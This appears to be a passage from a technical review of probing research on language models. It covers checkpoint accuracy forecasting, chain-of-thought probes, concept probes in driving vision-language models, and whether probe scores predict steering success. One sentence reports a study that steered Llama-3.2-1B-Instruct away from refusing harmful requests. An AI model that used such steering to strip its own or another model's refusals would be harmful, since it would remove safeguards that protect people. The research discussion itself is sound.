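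The loss baseline has a similar problem. It predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly from its loss on that question, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. A low AUROC shows that this loss doesn't identify the questions the model will get right. The researchers' claim is closer to saying that a checkpoint's overall training loss is a poor guide to its overall accuracy, which a low AUROC doesn't show.

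The probe performed almost as well with hidden states from only the first 16 of the 32 layers (average AUROC 0.773) as with those from all 32 (0.789). With only the first eight layers, its average AUROC was 0.701.

### Ranking questions and measuring progress

A probe trained on one checkpoint still ranks questions well on much later checkpoints. The probe from step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on its own checkpoint and 0.751 on the final one. A probe from step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 on the final checkpoint. Results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 and for Apertus 8B, a model from a different developer. A second design, which attached small trainable matrices to the model's weights, did much worse. Its AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.568, probably because its adjustments stopped fitting as the weights changed.

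But a team monitoring training usually wants to know whether the model as a whole is improving, which AUROC doesn't measure. The researchers' own test shows how large this problem can be. They damaged the OLMo 3 checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, then compared its actual average score with the average the probe predicted.

| Checkpoint | Actual score (%) | Predicted score (%) | AUROC |
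|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 51.6 | 0.789 |
| Some noise | 45.9 | 50.4 | 0.776 |
| More noise | 29.2 | 45.6 | 0.760 |

The probe predicted only about 30% of the drop in both cases. Its predictions did fall, so it could help detect a drop, but a team that relied on it to measure the drop would badly underestimate it.

On Apertus, the first probe's mean squared error also rose, from 0.080 at step 400,000 to 0.138 at step 2,627,000, while its AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74. Some of this increase in error is not due to the probe's age, because a probe trained on the last checkpoint also had an error of 0.109.

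One explanation is that the probe relies heavily on how hard a question is. Difficulty helps rank questions within a checkpoint, but it stays the same when the model gets better or worse. The study has no baseline that predicts success from the question's text alone or from an earlier checkpoint's results, so it is unclear how much the current hidden states add.

For practical use, the researchers suggest training the probe directly on the benchmark's test questions. This could make the problem worse, because the probe could memorise which questions the earlier checkpoint got right and make the same predictions for every later one.

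### When the probe saves time

Evaluating an OLMo 3 base checkpoint took 0.78 hours with generated answers and 0.05 hours with the probe. However, the probe first needed 5.9 hours of answer generation and 2.5 hours of training, so it saves time overall only from the twelfth evaluation.

The probe saves much more time per evaluation on models that write long answers. For the version of OLMo 3 trained to reason at length, the probe was 232 times as fast and made up for its almost 115 hours of preparation after nine evaluations. Its average AUROC on this model was also about 0.79, but it was lower on the hardest benchmarks, at 0.65 to 0.71 on AIME (competition mathematics) and 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA (graduate-level science).

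A simpler way to save time is to evaluate each checkpoint on fewer questions. Over 50 evaluations, testing 2% of the questions takes about as much time as using the probe. On MMLU, the probe's estimate of the overall score was off by 1.6 points, while the estimate from the 2% sample was off by 3.2. The probe's overall advantage is less convincing on the small benchmarks, because 2% of HumanEval's test set is a single question.

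The study doesn't report how the probe does on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Until someone tests this, a team that adds a new benchmark should expect to generate answers and train the probe again.

### Probes for useful reasoning states

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* are also trained on right and wrong answers, but the model gives these answers after one of its hidden states has been replaced. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and once with a prompt asking only for the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt with the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the copied state "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

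A state's label can differ from the outcome of the reasoning it came from. LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 69% of questions correctly after reasoning, but only 17% of its reasoning states were labeled recovering. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 77% and 28%. Some states labeled recovering came from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

The 25 tasks were GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on several facts) and 23 parts of BBH, with 9,120 questions in all. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each task and tested it on held-out questions. The average AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA (0.71 to 0.92 across tasks) and 0.80 for Qwen (0.52 to 0.93).

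These AUROCs did not correlate significantly with the models' task performance. The study gives the Spearman correlations, and the 95% intervals come from Fisher's formula.

| Probe AUROC against | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 95% interval | Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 0.30 | -0.11 to 0.62 | 0.16 | -0.25 to 0.52 |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 0.31 | -0.10 to 0.63 | -0.21 | -0.56 to 0.20 |
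| Gain from reasoning | -0.17 | -0.53 to 0.24 | 0.25 | -0.16 to 0.59 |

Weak correlations are to be expected because AUROC measures how well a probe separates recovering states from failed ones, not how many states are recovering. On LLaMA, the probe was weakest on Boolean Expressions, where 47% of the states were recovering and the model reached 84% accuracy with reasoning. It was third strongest on Geometric Shapes, where only 4% were recovering and accuracy was 41%, the lowest of any task.

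The answer format can also affect AUROC. On a yes-or-no question, copying in a useless state will sometimes produce the right answer by luck, so some "recovering" labels are probably accidental and no probe could predict them. Qwen's probes were weaker on the six tasks with two possible answers. Across all 25 tasks, the probes' AUROC correlated at -0.57 with the share of recovering states, but without those six tasks the correlation was -0.14.

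### What 25 tasks can rule out

With 25 tasks, any observed correlation between about -0.40 and 0.40 has a confidence interval that includes zero. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant result only about 30% of the time. The results make a true correlation of 0.7 or more unlikely, but they don't show that probe AUROC and accuracy are unrelated.

The real uncertainty is probably larger because the tasks aren't all independent. Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects each appear in three versions, with three, five and seven objects. Noise in the probe scores is unlikely to have hidden a strong relation, because the AUROCs varied little between test folds, with a median standard deviation of 0.011.

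Each point in these correlations is also a task, so they don't test whether probe scores can identify the better of two models. The published scores allow only a rough check. The model with the higher probe AUROC also had the higher accuracy with reasoning on 15 of 24 tasks, excluding one where the AUROCs were equal, but this could easily be chance. LLaMA had the higher average probe AUROC and Qwen had the higher average accuracy, but two models are far too few to establish a pattern.

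This study does test probes on unseen tasks. Each probe, applied to the other 24 tasks, scored above chance in 587 of the 600 pairs for both models. But average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for LLaMA and from 0.80 to 0.63 for Qwen. Probes transferred somewhat better between tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, and LLaMA's arithmetic probes were little better than chance on anything else. These labels differ from the in-training probe's, but the drop is still a reason to doubt that a probe trained on one set of benchmarks would work well on others.

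### Visual concepts in driving scenes

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) compares concept probes, which don't use a model's answers, with the answers of six small vision-language models. In these models, a vision encoder turns an image into features, a projector converts the features into input for a language model, and the language model answers questions about the image.

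A driving simulator produced sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a street scene contained a pedestrian. There were two sets for each of four concepts, with the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres. Linear probes were trained on 400 images per answer, and the test images came from a different simulated town.

The table compares the accuracy of the models' answers with the accuracy of probes on the last token's hidden state in the final layer, which the models use to choose their answers. Each figure is the average of the six models' published scores. The object is 5 metres away, except in the question about the side of the road, where it is 10 metres away. Chance accuracy is 20% for the counting questions and 50% for the rest.

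| Question | Models' answers (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| Is there a traffic barrel? | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| How many pedestrians? | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| How many traffic barrels? | 84.9 | 97.1 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 73.2 | 97.8 |
| On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | 93.0 | 99.4 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 49.7 | 64.1 |
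| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 46.0 | 81.7 |

Probe accuracy correlates strongly with the models' accuracy across the eight questions (about 0.86 after correcting for chance). Much of this correlation comes from the two questions about direction, where both accuracies are low.

Probe accuracy is a poor predictor of which model answers most accurately. Averaged over the eight questions, the six models' probe accuracies range from 89.2% to 92.3%, while their answer accuracies range from 71.3% to 82.5%. The correlation between the two averages is 0.54, but with six models its 95% interval runs from about -0.49 to 0.94. VST-RL has the highest probe accuracy, yet its answers are 5.6 points less accurate than those of the best model, Ovis2.5. A model chosen at random would be 6.0 points less accurate than Ovis2.5 on average.

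### Perceptual and cognitive failure

The blinker question shows most clearly how a model can fail when the answer is decodable.

| Model | Answers (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 100 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5 | 50 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 100 | 99.9 |
| VST-SFT | 58 | 98.1 |
| VST-RL | 81 | 99.7 |
| DriveFusionQA | 50 | 89.2 |

Probes are equally accurate on InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, but InternVL3.5 answers correctly only half the time, while Qwen3-VL always does. Theodoridis and colleagues call InternVL3.5's kind of error a cognitive failure, in which a linear probe can decode the concept from the final layer but the model still answers wrongly. In a perceptual failure, the probe can't decode the concept either. The closest example is the question about which way a pedestrian is walking, where the probes are only 61% to 67% accurate and the models answer at chance.

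The distinction is useful because the two failures probably need different remedies. The researchers suggest a better vision encoder for perceptual failures and better training in connecting visual features to words for cognitive failures. The two VST models, which are the same model before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, fit this suggestion. That stage raised accuracy on the blinker question from 58% to 81%, although the probe had little room to improve. However, accuracy on the direction of the bicycle fell from 49% to 38%.

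Many cases mix both failures. For the bicycle, the average probe is wrong 18% of the time and the models 54%. The researchers set no probe accuracy above which a failure counts as cognitive, so the two terms describe the ends of a scale.

A probe could also score well by using some detail of the simulated images. To check this, the researchers tested two sets of probes on real street photographs. Accuracy was 82% to 98% for detecting whether a pedestrian was present and 62% to 90% for counting pedestrians, although the counting test had only 52 images. The researchers had no suitable photographs for the blinker question.

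The wording of a question can also create or remove a cognitive failure. In the main test, the prompt listed the possible answers and asked for a single word. The researchers also asked each question without these instructions and counted the possible answer to which the model assigned the higher probability as its response. On the blinker question, accuracy fell from 100% to 50% for Ovis2.5 and from 100% to 52% for Qwen3-VL. A model may therefore fail to use decodable information only when the question is asked in a particular way.

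Some of these failures may occur because the model always answers "left", whatever the image shows, which would give an accuracy of exactly 50%. Its hidden states could still differ between the two kinds of image, but not by enough to change the most probable word. The model would then resemble a probe that ranks examples well but has a badly placed threshold.

Theodoridis and colleagues looked for another cause in the models' output scores, which determine how probable each token is. They trained a small classifier on these scores that could use only a few tokens. In many cases it closed most of the gap between the model and the probe by using tokens close in meaning to the possible answers, such as the fragment "tw" when the right answer was "two". Several similar tokens may divide the probability that would otherwise go to the correct one. In other cases the classifier found no useful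 tokens, or only unrelated ones, so this can't explain every cognitive failure.

The same pattern appears outside driving. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that vision-language models were worse at classifying images than their own vision encoders, even though probes on the language model's last layer did about as well as the encoders. They also cite Vompa and colleagues (2025), who found that models' answers were usually less accurate than linear classifiers trained on the models' activations.

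### Distance and the position of information

Distance makes every concept harder to decode, some much more than others. Probes for the presence of a pedestrian or barrel were almost perfect from 5 to 20 metres and less accurate from 30 to 50. The blinker and the bicycle's direction were hard to decode from 20 metres onwards, but probes could still decode which side of the road the pedestrian was on at longer distances.

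Size probably explains much of this. At 30 metres, a pedestrian covers about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, and a barrel about 34 by 43. But the probes' design may exaggerate the effect in the vision encoder. Most of those probes use features averaged over the whole image, and a pedestrian at 30 metres fills only about 0.2% of it.

The language model can recover part of the loss because it receives the separate features rather than their average. It also receives the question, so it can pick out the features that matter. For Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy for a pedestrian at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy).

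Averaging can also hide a concept at short distances. At the end of the vision encoder, probes on averaged features were only 53% to 58% accurate on the blinker question, yet Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered it perfectly. Averaging removes the information about whether a bright light was on the left or the right. Averaging the left and right sides of the image separately gave chance-corrected accuracy at 5 metres of about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL. In the middle layers of the language model, probes could then read the answer even from averaged features, with chance-corrected accuracy rising from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two layers.

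Probe scores for the direction of a pedestrian or bicycle show no such rise. For Ovis2.5, the separate averages contained useful information about direction at 5 and 10 metres, but the language model didn't turn it into a form that a linear probe could read well. A low score in the final layer therefore doesn't always mean the vision encoder missed the concept. Probes at several layers can help locate where the information becomes unreadable, which a single accuracy figure for the model can't do.

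### Concept labels and correctness labels

A concept probe measures one condition for a correct answer. Let $D$ mean that the probe reads the concept correctly from an image, and let $A$ mean that the model answers correctly. The model's accuracy is then

$$P(A) = P(D)\,P(A \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(A \mid \text{not } D)$$

Probe accuracy is $P(D)$, the chance that the concept is readable. It provides no information about $P(A \mid D)$, the chance that the model answers correctly when the concept is readable. For InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL on the blinker question, $P(D)$ is 0.999, so their accuracies of 50% and 100% depend almost entirely on $P(A \mid D)$. By contrast, the probes on Ravichander and colleagues' encoders detected properties the encoders didn't need to succeed at the task.

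A probe trained on correctness avoids this gap because its label is $A$ itself. If a model reads the image correctly but chooses the wrong word, the label is "wrong", and the probe can learn to predict the mistake. Averaging the probe's predicted probabilities is a better way to forecast overall accuracy than relying on its AUROC.

The disadvantage is that training a correctness probe requires collecting the model's answers first. Training the OLMo 3 probe took about 30,000 questions with eight answers each, and those answers already show how accurate the checkpoint is. A correctness probe is therefore of little use for comparing finished models, unless a probe trained on one model works on another, which none of the three studies tested. It is more useful for later checkpoints of the same model, if the team occasionally generates answers to check whether the predictions have drifted.

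Concept probes need labelled inputs but not the model's answers, so they are easier to apply to many models. They are most informative when they fail on the final layer, because the model chooses its answer by a linear calculation on the same hidden state. If a well-trained linear probe can't separate two cases there, the model is unlikely to separate them in its answers. In the driving study, the probes were weakest on the two questions about direction, and no model got more than 53% right on either.

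## Probe accuracy and the success of steering

Researchers steer a language model by adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs, hoping to change what it writes. Many take the vector from a probe, assuming that a direction that detects a concept well will also push the model towards it. The accuracy of trained probes has often been a poor predictor of steering's effect on the output. A cruder score that needs no training has predicted it much better, though partly because of how the score and the effect are measured.

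### Difference-of-means steering and the logit lens

The simplest steering vector is a difference of means. Researchers average the hidden states at layer $\ell$ over prompts with the target answer and over other prompts, then subtract:

$$d_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{target}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\text{other}}$$

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tries to predict when adding this vector works. For prompts about continents, for example, the vector might run from those whose answer is "Europe" to those whose answer is "Asia". Billa adds it to the "Europe" prompts and measures $\Delta P$, the rise in the probability of "Asia" as the next token.

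The forecast comes from the logit lens, a technique that a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only to the last hidden state. The logit lens applies it to an intermediate layer, as though the model had stopped there. Its accuracy over $N$ prompts is

$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v = t_i\Big]$$

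which is the share of prompts for which the highest-scoring token is the right answer, $t_i$. Norm is the model's final normalisation step. Billa's main model, Gemma-2-2B, chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess is almost never right.

A linear probe can use any direction that separates its training examples, whereas the lens has no parameters to fit and can use only the directions the model uses to score words.

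### Which concepts respond to steering

Billa wrote 25 families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "metal" and "wood". Each family has about 22 items per answer and uses consistent templates. For each family, Billa compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest $\Delta P$ at any layer. For each model, 23 or 24 families gave usable results.

| Model | Spearman correlation (families) | Only families with lens accuracy above 10% |
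|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

The last column matters because many concepts score near zero on both measures. On Gemma, half of the families have a peak lens accuracy below 10%, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 2.4 percentage points in any of them. Those families alone guarantee a fairly high correlation across all families. Among the other twelve, the correlation is 0.52, with a 95% interval from about -0.08 to 0.84. When the low-accuracy families are excluded, the correlation is much stronger on the two largest models, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.95 for Llama.

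Billa suggests that steering is probably viable when peak lens accuracy is above 10% and not worth trying when it is below 5%. On Gemma, the advice about accuracy below 5% looks safer, because steering still moved five of the twelve families above 10% by less than four points.

The forecast failed when the tasks differed in kind. Billa also used five looser families: arithmetic, geography, sequences (such as days of the week), word transformations (such as opposites) and analogies. Across mixed families like these, the correlation was 0.18, with a p-value of 0.54. Those figures imply about 14 data points, which would give a 95% confidence interval from -0.39 to 0.65. The earlier correlation of 0.86 lies outside that interval, so the drop is probably not just noise.

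Billa blames differences in the number of possible answers, the number of target prompts and the prompt format. Controlling for these differences is reasonable in an experiment, but the high correlations don't apply to the mixed list that a team deciding what to steer will usually have.

### Which layer to steer at

Steering with a concept also requires choosing a layer. Across Gemma's 26 layers, the Spearman correlation between lens accuracy and $\Delta P$ ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 in the five looser families, and was 0.78 when Billa pooled all 130 points. However, both measures rise with depth, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was lower, at 0.51.

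The fall from 0.78 to 0.51 doesn't show exactly how much depth explains, because 0.78 is a Spearman correlation and 0.51 is a Pearson correlation. In the sequence family, the partial correlation was the higher of the two (0.87 against 0.81). For geography, it was 0.37 and not quite significant.

The 130 points also contain less information than a reader might expect. Lens accuracy was zero for 80 of them, which cover layers 0 to 15 in all five families. The steering vectors for analogies and word transformations came from only three and four target prompts, respectively.

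Billa then compared several ways of choosing a layer. The table gives $\Delta P$ at the layer each method picks. The trained probe is a logistic regression. It has no result for two families because they had too few target prompts.

| Family | Best possible layer | Logit lens | Always the second-to-last layer | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
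| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the steering layer by the lens's accuracy works almost perfectly, but always steering at the second-to-last layer does nearly as well, with 97% of the best possible effect on average. For geography, the lens's accuracy peaks at the last layer, where steering does almost nothing. Choosing by accuracy gives the right layer in this comparison only because Billa excluded the last layer as anomalous.

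The common habit of steering at the middle layer did far worse. At layer 13 the vectors had almost no effect in any family.

The trained probe failed badly on sequences, less badly on geography and hardly at all on arithmetic. Billa reports that it was over 93% accurate at every layer for all five families, including early layers where steering had no effect. With 2,304 numbers in each hidden state, logistic regression can separate almost any two small groups.

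The unequal group sizes may explain part of that accuracy, since the sequence family has 10 target prompts and 423 others. If the probe separates the same two groups as the steering vector, as Billa's description suggests, a probe that labels every prompt as non-target would be 97.7% accurate. When accuracy is that high at every layer, the differences between layers are only noise, so accuracy can't be used to choose a layer.

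A detection score predicted steering success better when the score varied more across layers. In a separate test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa steered the model away from refusing harmful requests, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. The two kinds of prompt were 65% to 88% separable in the first layers and almost perfectly separable later. Across the layers tested, separability and steering effect had a correlation of 0.945. Both also rise with depth here, and the correlation is not corrected for depth.

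### What the geography prompts contain

Billa also trained a nonlinear probe, a small network that corrects the hidden state before the output matrix is applied. The gap between its accuracy and the lens's is meant to measure how much information a layer contains that the output matrix can't yet use. The table gives each method's best layer on Gemma.

| Accuracy (%) | Model's own answers | Logit lens | Nonlinear probe |
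|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 77.8 | 71.1 | 95.4 |
| Arithmetic | 65.7 | 68.6 | 90.4 |
| Word transformation | 62.3 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Analogy | 71.6 | 45.1 | 62.9 |
| Geography | 60.1 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Geography has by far the widest gap. Billa interprets such a gap as a sign that the model encodes the answer nonlinearly, so difference-of-means steering fails even though the information is there.

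The 100% is hard to take at face value. The model answers only 60.1% of these prompts correctly. The probe has about 2.4 million parameters and was trained on 80% of the family's 564 prompts, so it could have learned many of the answers itself. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would have tested for this, but Billa reports none.

The 28% may be too low. It comes from the last layer, where the lens performs the same computation the model uses to produce its answer, so the lens and the model should be equally accurate. Billa attributes the anomaly to a mismatch in normalisation on some other models but couldn't explain it on Gemma. An error in reading that layer seems at least as likely as a peculiarity of Gemma.

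Most of the gap may be linear. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction at each layer. At layer 22, it raised accuracy on geography from 26.0% to 69.8%, so a linear method can recover much of what the ordinary lens misses. The information seems to be in the hidden state in a linear form, but along directions that don't line up with the words the model has to produce.

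The tuned lens decoded better but was worse at predicting which layer was best for steering. It identified the best layer only for geography. For analogies, steering at the layer it indicated had 8% of the best possible effect.

### How much of the correlation is built in

The lens and the steering outcome share the same output matrix, so some correlation between them is unavoidable. The derivation is short. Each layer adds its own output to the hidden state, so a vector $d_\ell$ added at layer $\ell$ is still part of the sum at the end. If the later layers barely react to it, the last hidden state also moves by $d_\ell$. Ignoring normalisation, the score of the target token $t$ then rises by $w_t \cdot d_\ell$, where $w_t$ is that token's row in $W_U$. Substituting the difference of means for $d_\ell$ gives

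$$w_t \cdot d_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{target}}\,(w_t \cdot h_\ell) - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{other}}\,(w_t \cdot h_\ell)$$

The right-hand side is how much higher the lens scores the target word on target prompts than on other prompts. Under this approximation, steering works exactly as well as the lens separates the two sets of prompts.

Billa uses a version of this argument to explain why the lens works. It also explains why trained probes can fail at steering. A probe may find a direction that perfectly separates "Europe" prompts from "Asia" prompts even though $w_t \cdot d_\ell$ is close to zero. Adding that direction won't make the word "Asia" more likely unless a later layer responds to it.

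A correlation built into the experiment is as useful as any other for choosing a layer. It is weaker evidence that concepts are, in general, easier to control when they are easier to read, because the experiment measures both on the same scale.

Two results suggest the overlap isn't the whole explanation. Applying the output matrix to the steering vector itself predicts $\Delta P$ somewhat less well than lens accuracy does (0.73 to 0.84 on three models). Lens accuracy on Gemma also correlates at 0.88 with steering effects on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different output matrix.

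But those results could also arise because some prompts make the answer words likely in any model. Suppose that steering toward either of two concepts adds 2 to its target token's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged, which multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. A token with a probability of 20% would rise to 65%, while one at 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%. If a prompt mostly leads the model to some other word, lens accuracy and $\Delta P$ will both be near zero, whatever the hidden states contain.

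On Gemma, lens accuracy may measure little more than this. It reaches at most 49.5% on any two-answer family, and a lens that always gave the same one of the two answers would get about 50%. Parity could be an example, since the lens is right on 26.5% of prompts about even and odd numbers, but steering towards "odd" raised that word's probability by only 0.6 points. When Billa applied the output matrix to the parity vector, "odd" ranked 15,198th among the tokens.

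Vector length is another complication. Billa adds each difference of means at its full length, so concepts whose two groups lie farther apart get longer steering vectors. The continent vector is about eight times as long as the parity vector. Across the ten families with published lengths, vector length has a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the steering effect, compared with 0.55 for lens accuracy. Ten families are far too few to say which predicts the effect better, but a fair comparison between concepts would need to control the length of the added vector.

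It would also help to know whether the lens predicts the results better than simpler measures, such as the model's accuracy on the same prompts or the probability of the answer words before steering. Billa suggests checking that probability, but doesn't report how well either measure would have predicted the results.

All these results concern single-token answers, but Billa also checked that steering could change longer text. Adding the vector from London to Paris at layer 22 made Gemma complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding it at the middle layer changed nothing. These are demonstrations on 20 prompts per city, and nobody has systematically tested the forecast on styles or attitudes that no single word expresses.

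### The best probe is rarely the best steering vector

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). To control for steering strength, they compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured by how much steering changed the models' predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

Their directions form a continuous range,

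$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ describes how hidden states vary among examples of the same class. With a very large $\lambda$, the formula gives the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the direction turns away from dimensions in which examples of the same class differ a lot, which usually makes it a better probe.

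An invented two-dimensional example shows why probing and steering can conflict. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in the first dimension and not at all in the second, and within each class both dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which has an AUROC of about 0.76 as a probe. The best probe is proportional to $(1, -0.9)$ and has an AUROC of about 0.95, because it uses the second dimension to cancel noise in the first. But steering along it lowers the second dimension, which has nothing to do with the concept, almost as much as it raises the first.

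The experiments mostly followed this pattern. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops and measured the odds of positive words against negative ones. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 when the researchers also varied the layer.

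A good probe direction can steer less effectively than the difference of means, and the size of the gap depends on the concept and the texts. The researchers used different texts for probing and steering in the main experiments, then repeated the test with matched texts. The table gives the steering effect of a direction near the best probe ($\lambda$ equal to the average within-class variance) as a share of the effect of the difference of means.

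| | Truthfulness | Truthfulness, matched | Sentiment | Sentiment, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Gemma's 1.30 is an exception mainly because the difference of means steered much less strongly there, with an effect of 0.19 instead of 0.56. The matched sentiment figures probably overstate the loss, because the best probes for those texts were closer to the difference of means than the direction in the table was.

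The third concept was whether the model knows the answer to a question. Sadeghi and Becker steered towards "unknown" and measured the share of uncertain wrong answers that became "I don't know". In LLaMA, the probe direction raised this share by 32 points, and the difference of means raised it by 44. In Qwen and Gemma, the two directions had about equal effects. Most of the "unknown" examples were questions the models already declined to answer, so the result may be more about steering towards a habit of abstaining than about knowledge.

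These probes are computed from a formula rather than trained, and trained probes could behave differently. The steering measure for truthfulness also records a change in likelihood, which may be too small to change the answer.

### AUROC across layers

Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep is a better test than Billa's of whether probes can guide the choice of layer, because its groups are closer to equal in size and it uses AUROC instead of accuracy. These are the results for LLaMA, which has 32 layers. The steering effect comes from steering with the difference of means.

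| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

From layer 10 to layer 28, AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for both concepts, but the effect of steering fell forty-fold for truthfulness and nearly quadrupled for sentiment. The researchers set the permitted side effect separately for each layer, so the steering figures aren't strictly comparable, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop for truthfulness. Both concepts had their best probe at layer 14, so choosing the layer by probe score would give 73% of the highest steering effect for truthfulness and 75% for sentiment.

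The results also limit how useful the logit lens is for choosing where to steer. Steering for truthfulness worked best around a third of the way through the model, but steering at that depth had no effect on the one-word facts in Billa's study.

Other studies have had conflicting results on whether detection scores predict steering success. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. Across four kinds of hint on GPQA, it found no relation between probe AUROC and the steering effect in any model. Four data points can't rule out a relation, since the confidence interval for even a correlation of 0.9 would include zero.

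*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that separation between the classes did predict steering success. It used the discriminability index, which is the distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes, and measured it along the difference of means. That choice could explain the better result, because the score describes the same vector that researchers will add, whereas a separately trained probe can score well by using a different direction.

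Like the correctness probes in the previous section, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the outcome as the label, in this case whether a steering attempt succeeds. It aims to predict this from the model's internal states before the model has written its full response.

### The same methods scored on detection and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods rather than layers or concepts. The researchers used lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a language model write training examples for each concept (144 in the main experiments). They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and how well it steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards it.

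The detection test included difficult negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For steering, a language model acted as judge and gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that mentions the bridge in every line and is otherwise gibberish gets nothing. Researchers who measured only the probability of a target word would probably have counted that response as a success.

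Difference-of-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every other method, followed by fine-tuning. The best method for detection was therefore not the best for steering, although this mostly shows that changing hidden states wasn't the best way to control these models.

Among methods that change hidden states, good detection and good steering went together to some extent. Difference-of-means was better than sparse autoencoders on both tests, though Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute how poorly sparse autoencoders steer. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, was competitive on both, but they trained its single vector for detection and steering at once. Joint training is a sensible response to the conflict between the two uses, but it means ReFT-r1's success doesn't show that a vector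 trained only for detection would steer well.

Sadeghi and Becker summarise the AxBench results as showing that trained linear probes and difference-of-means can detect a concept equally well and still differ when used to intervene. A team couldn't have used detection scores to choose which method to steer with.

### Moving a probe's reading

Some studies check steering with the probe itself. They add the vector, apply the probe to the new hidden state and count the attempt as successful if the probe now detects the concept. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, did this with a logistic probe whose regularisation they tuned on validation data. If $g(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, reaching a target probability $p_0$ means moving the hidden state along the probe's direction by

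$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(p_0) - g(h)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the probe's score is -2, its weight vector has length 0.5 and the target is 99.99%, the required $\alpha$ is about 22.

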